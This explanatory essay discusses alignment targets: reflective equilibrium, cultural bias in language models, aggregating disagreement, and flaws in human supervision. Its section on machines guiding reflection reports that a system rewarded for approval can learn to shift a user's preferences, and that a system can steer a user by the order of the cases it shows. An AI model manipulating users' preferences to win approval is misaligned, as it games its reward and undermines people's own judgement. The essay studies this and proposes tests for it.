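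The physicians who answered 95% might have followed the rule that a test with a 5% false positive rate makes a positive result 95% likely to be right. If they tested people for smallpox, which no longer exists outside laboratories, about 5% would still test positive, and the rule would give each of them a 95% chance of having smallpox. A physician who can't accept this has to give up the rule. In other cases, people keep the judgement and change the rule. For example, someone who believes that courts should use any fact that improves their predictions may also be sure that they shouldn't refuse bail because of a person's ethnicity. Most people would add an exception to the rule.

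John Rawls applied this method to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the narrow version of the method, people look for principles that fit these judgements and make only minor corrections. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics, which may change their minds completely.

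Rawls doubted that anyone could finish the process of wide reflective equilibrium, so a developer who used it would have to decide when a person had reflected enough. There is also no established way to compute the result. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) proposed a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* and noted that almost nobody had tried before. Critics also object that a person's rules and judgements can agree with one another and still be bad, so someone with consistent prejudices could pass the test. One alternative is to adopt the rules that best serve the purpose of a practice. This works for diagnosis but is harder when people disagree about the purpose.

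### The hiring manager's two standards

Reflection is most useful when a person's choices conflict with what she says she values, as with the hiring manager who wants varied educational backgrounds but favours candidates with elite degrees. Keswani and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have traditionally trusted people's choices over their statements.

They suggest showing her the conflict privately, asking why she thinks it exists, and letting her decide whether the model or her own decisions should change. She might say the elite graduates had taken harder courses, in which case the system should consider courses instead of universities. Or she might recognise a habit she falls into when tired and tell the system to avoid it. Keswani and colleagues admit there is little evidence about the best way to do this.

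What the manager says may also be a poor guide to what she values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that people often repeat political slogans when they describe their values in their own words, and a system can't tell a slogan from the value behind it. If she says she believes in diversity, the system would need to ask which choices she thinks that requires.

### When the machine guides the reflection

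The system that shows the manager her conflict also determines how to present it. She may abandon her commitment to varied education if it first shows her ten recruits from elite universities who succeeded, or hold to it more firmly if it first shows her ten who failed. All 20 cases could be real, and she would regard either conclusion as her own considered view.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports an argument by Carroll and colleagues that training methods which assume people's preferences never change can reward a system for changing them. For example, if a system earns a reward whenever the manager approves of its choice, it can earn that reward by learning what she wants or by getting her to want what it already offers.

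The influence could also be unintended and much broader. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) raises the concern that people who see one style of step-by-step reasoning everywhere will come to see it as the correct way to reason. They would then endorse AI reasoning partly because they had learned that standard from AI. Discussion facilitators face a similar problem, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that they train to spot imbalances in power and argument. An AI in that role might also state false information with confidence.

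A conclusion can still be a person's own when others have influenced it, as when a friend's good question helps her think. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a judgement is stable if the person would still hold it whichever questions she was asked from a suitable range. On this view, the manager owns a conclusion she reached with an AI's questions if they helped her towards a stable judgement. The difficulty is deciding which questions belong in the range, especially if the AI that asks the questions also makes that decision.

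Researchers could test for undue influence by randomly assigning managers to systems that present the same facts in different orders. If managers reached similar conclusions regardless of the order, researchers would have more reason to treat those conclusions as the managers' own. A large difference would mean that the systems were influencing the standard they were supposed to follow.

### Which people?

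Psychologists long described "human" reasoning from studies of a small part of humanity. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues named this group WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) and showed that it is unusual by world standards. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which people language models resemble. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70 across the 49 countries with data on cultural distance).

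That survey covers values and attitudes. To study reasoning, Atari and colleagues used a task in which people say which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Psychologists call it analytic to pair things by category, like hair and beard, and holistic to pair them by relationship, like shampoo and hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair by category, while people in many other societies more often pair by relationship. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

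Neither answer is a mistake, so logic and probability can't settle which one a machine should give. The same may be true of some other differences. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) cites research in which cultures differed in how much people attribute behaviour to character rather than to the situation, and in whether they resolve contradictions by compromise or logical argument.

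The evidence is mixed on whether models adapt to the language of their users. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT reasoned more holistically in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025) dispute that conclusion in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) studied words like "this" and "that", whose meaning depends on where the speaker stands. When people had to take someone else's perspective on a nearby object, 86.0% of Chinese speakers chose the same answer, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. The models answered similarly in both languages.

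Telling a model which culture to represent doesn't reliably work. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models matched American survey answers closely and Chinese ones poorly, even when prompted in Chinese or told to answer as someone from China. Language is also an unreliable signal of a user's culture, because many people work in English without sharing American values.

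People in the same profession also differ, but they accept some differences more readily than others. Military medics, for example, tolerate different attitudes to personal risk in a colleague, but many reject favouritism towards the colleague's own group. A triage system might therefore let the weight on a medic's own safety vary within the range the profession accepts, but give no weight to a casualty's group. Removing group membership from the data wouldn't guarantee this, because a uniform or a place of injury could reveal the group. A tester could describe the same casualty twice, changing only the group and the details that reveal it, and check that the priority stays the same.

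### Settling disagreements

A private assistant can reason differently for each user, but a system that decides on bail or allocates organs must apply one standard to everyone. Averaging people's answers is a poor way to find that standard. If half a panel of physicians say 95% and the other half say 2%, the average is 48.5%, which none of them believes. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly argues that one moderate answer about values can hide several groups with incompatible views.

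Voting can fail as well. Suppose three doctors rank the principles a triage system might put first:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Urgency | Benefit | Waiting time |
| Doctor 2 | Benefit | Waiting time | Urgency |
| Doctor 3 | Waiting time | Urgency | Benefit |

Two of the three doctors rank urgency above benefit, two rank benefit above waiting time, and two rank waiting time above urgency. Each doctor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's rankings form a cycle, so a machine that tried to follow the majority would have no principle to rank first.

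Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the idea that people with different values can agree on principles through fair deliberation, without one side imposing its view. Since people can't negotiate before every decision, they propose that AI systems approximate the outcome of such a negotiation, with effort that varies by situation. This applies resource rationality to the machine's own limits. However, the approximation could be wrong, and predicting what people would agree to is not the same as obtaining their agreement.

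*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects people's combined preferences as a target. It argues that evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and loyalty to one's tribe, and that these values can harm large modern societies even when people agree on them. Someone still has to choose the aspirations, and a developer who did so alone would be imposing a view. But many of the medics already reject favouritism towards their own group, so the choice needn't come from outside.

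*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as partly a matter of governance. A system can serve a hospital's managers well and its patients badly, so calling the system aligned makes little sense without specifying for whom, how closely and with what trade-offs.

### Studying the people who supervise AI

All three standards, including the normative one, depend on people at some point, because people choose the training data, rate a model's answers and check its work. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely a human problem and identify five weaknesses in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and change with context, their values conflict, and their attention is limited. They also struggle to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and often lack the expertise to verify an answer.

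The first weakness could affect training. If developers asked those physicians to rate a model's answers to the same question, nearly half might mark 95% as right and 2% as wrong. Training on their ratings could then teach the model to neglect base rates, even if the developers wanted it to follow Bayes' rule. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, lists other known distortions. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two answers people prefer, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and they often stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough. Researchers have rarely studied how these distortions affect people's ratings of long written answers.

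They also question whether alignment has a fixed target, since values vary between people and cultures, change over time, and may change further as people talk to AI systems. Psychologists can measure such changes and could help developers design ratings that distort people's judgements less, for example by giving physicians counts instead of percentages. But developers can't determine from measurement alone which human tendencies to correct. A study might show that physicians neglect base rates and that medics refuse to favour their own group. Concluding that an AI should avoid the first tendency and copy the second would require further judgements, about probability and fairness respectively.
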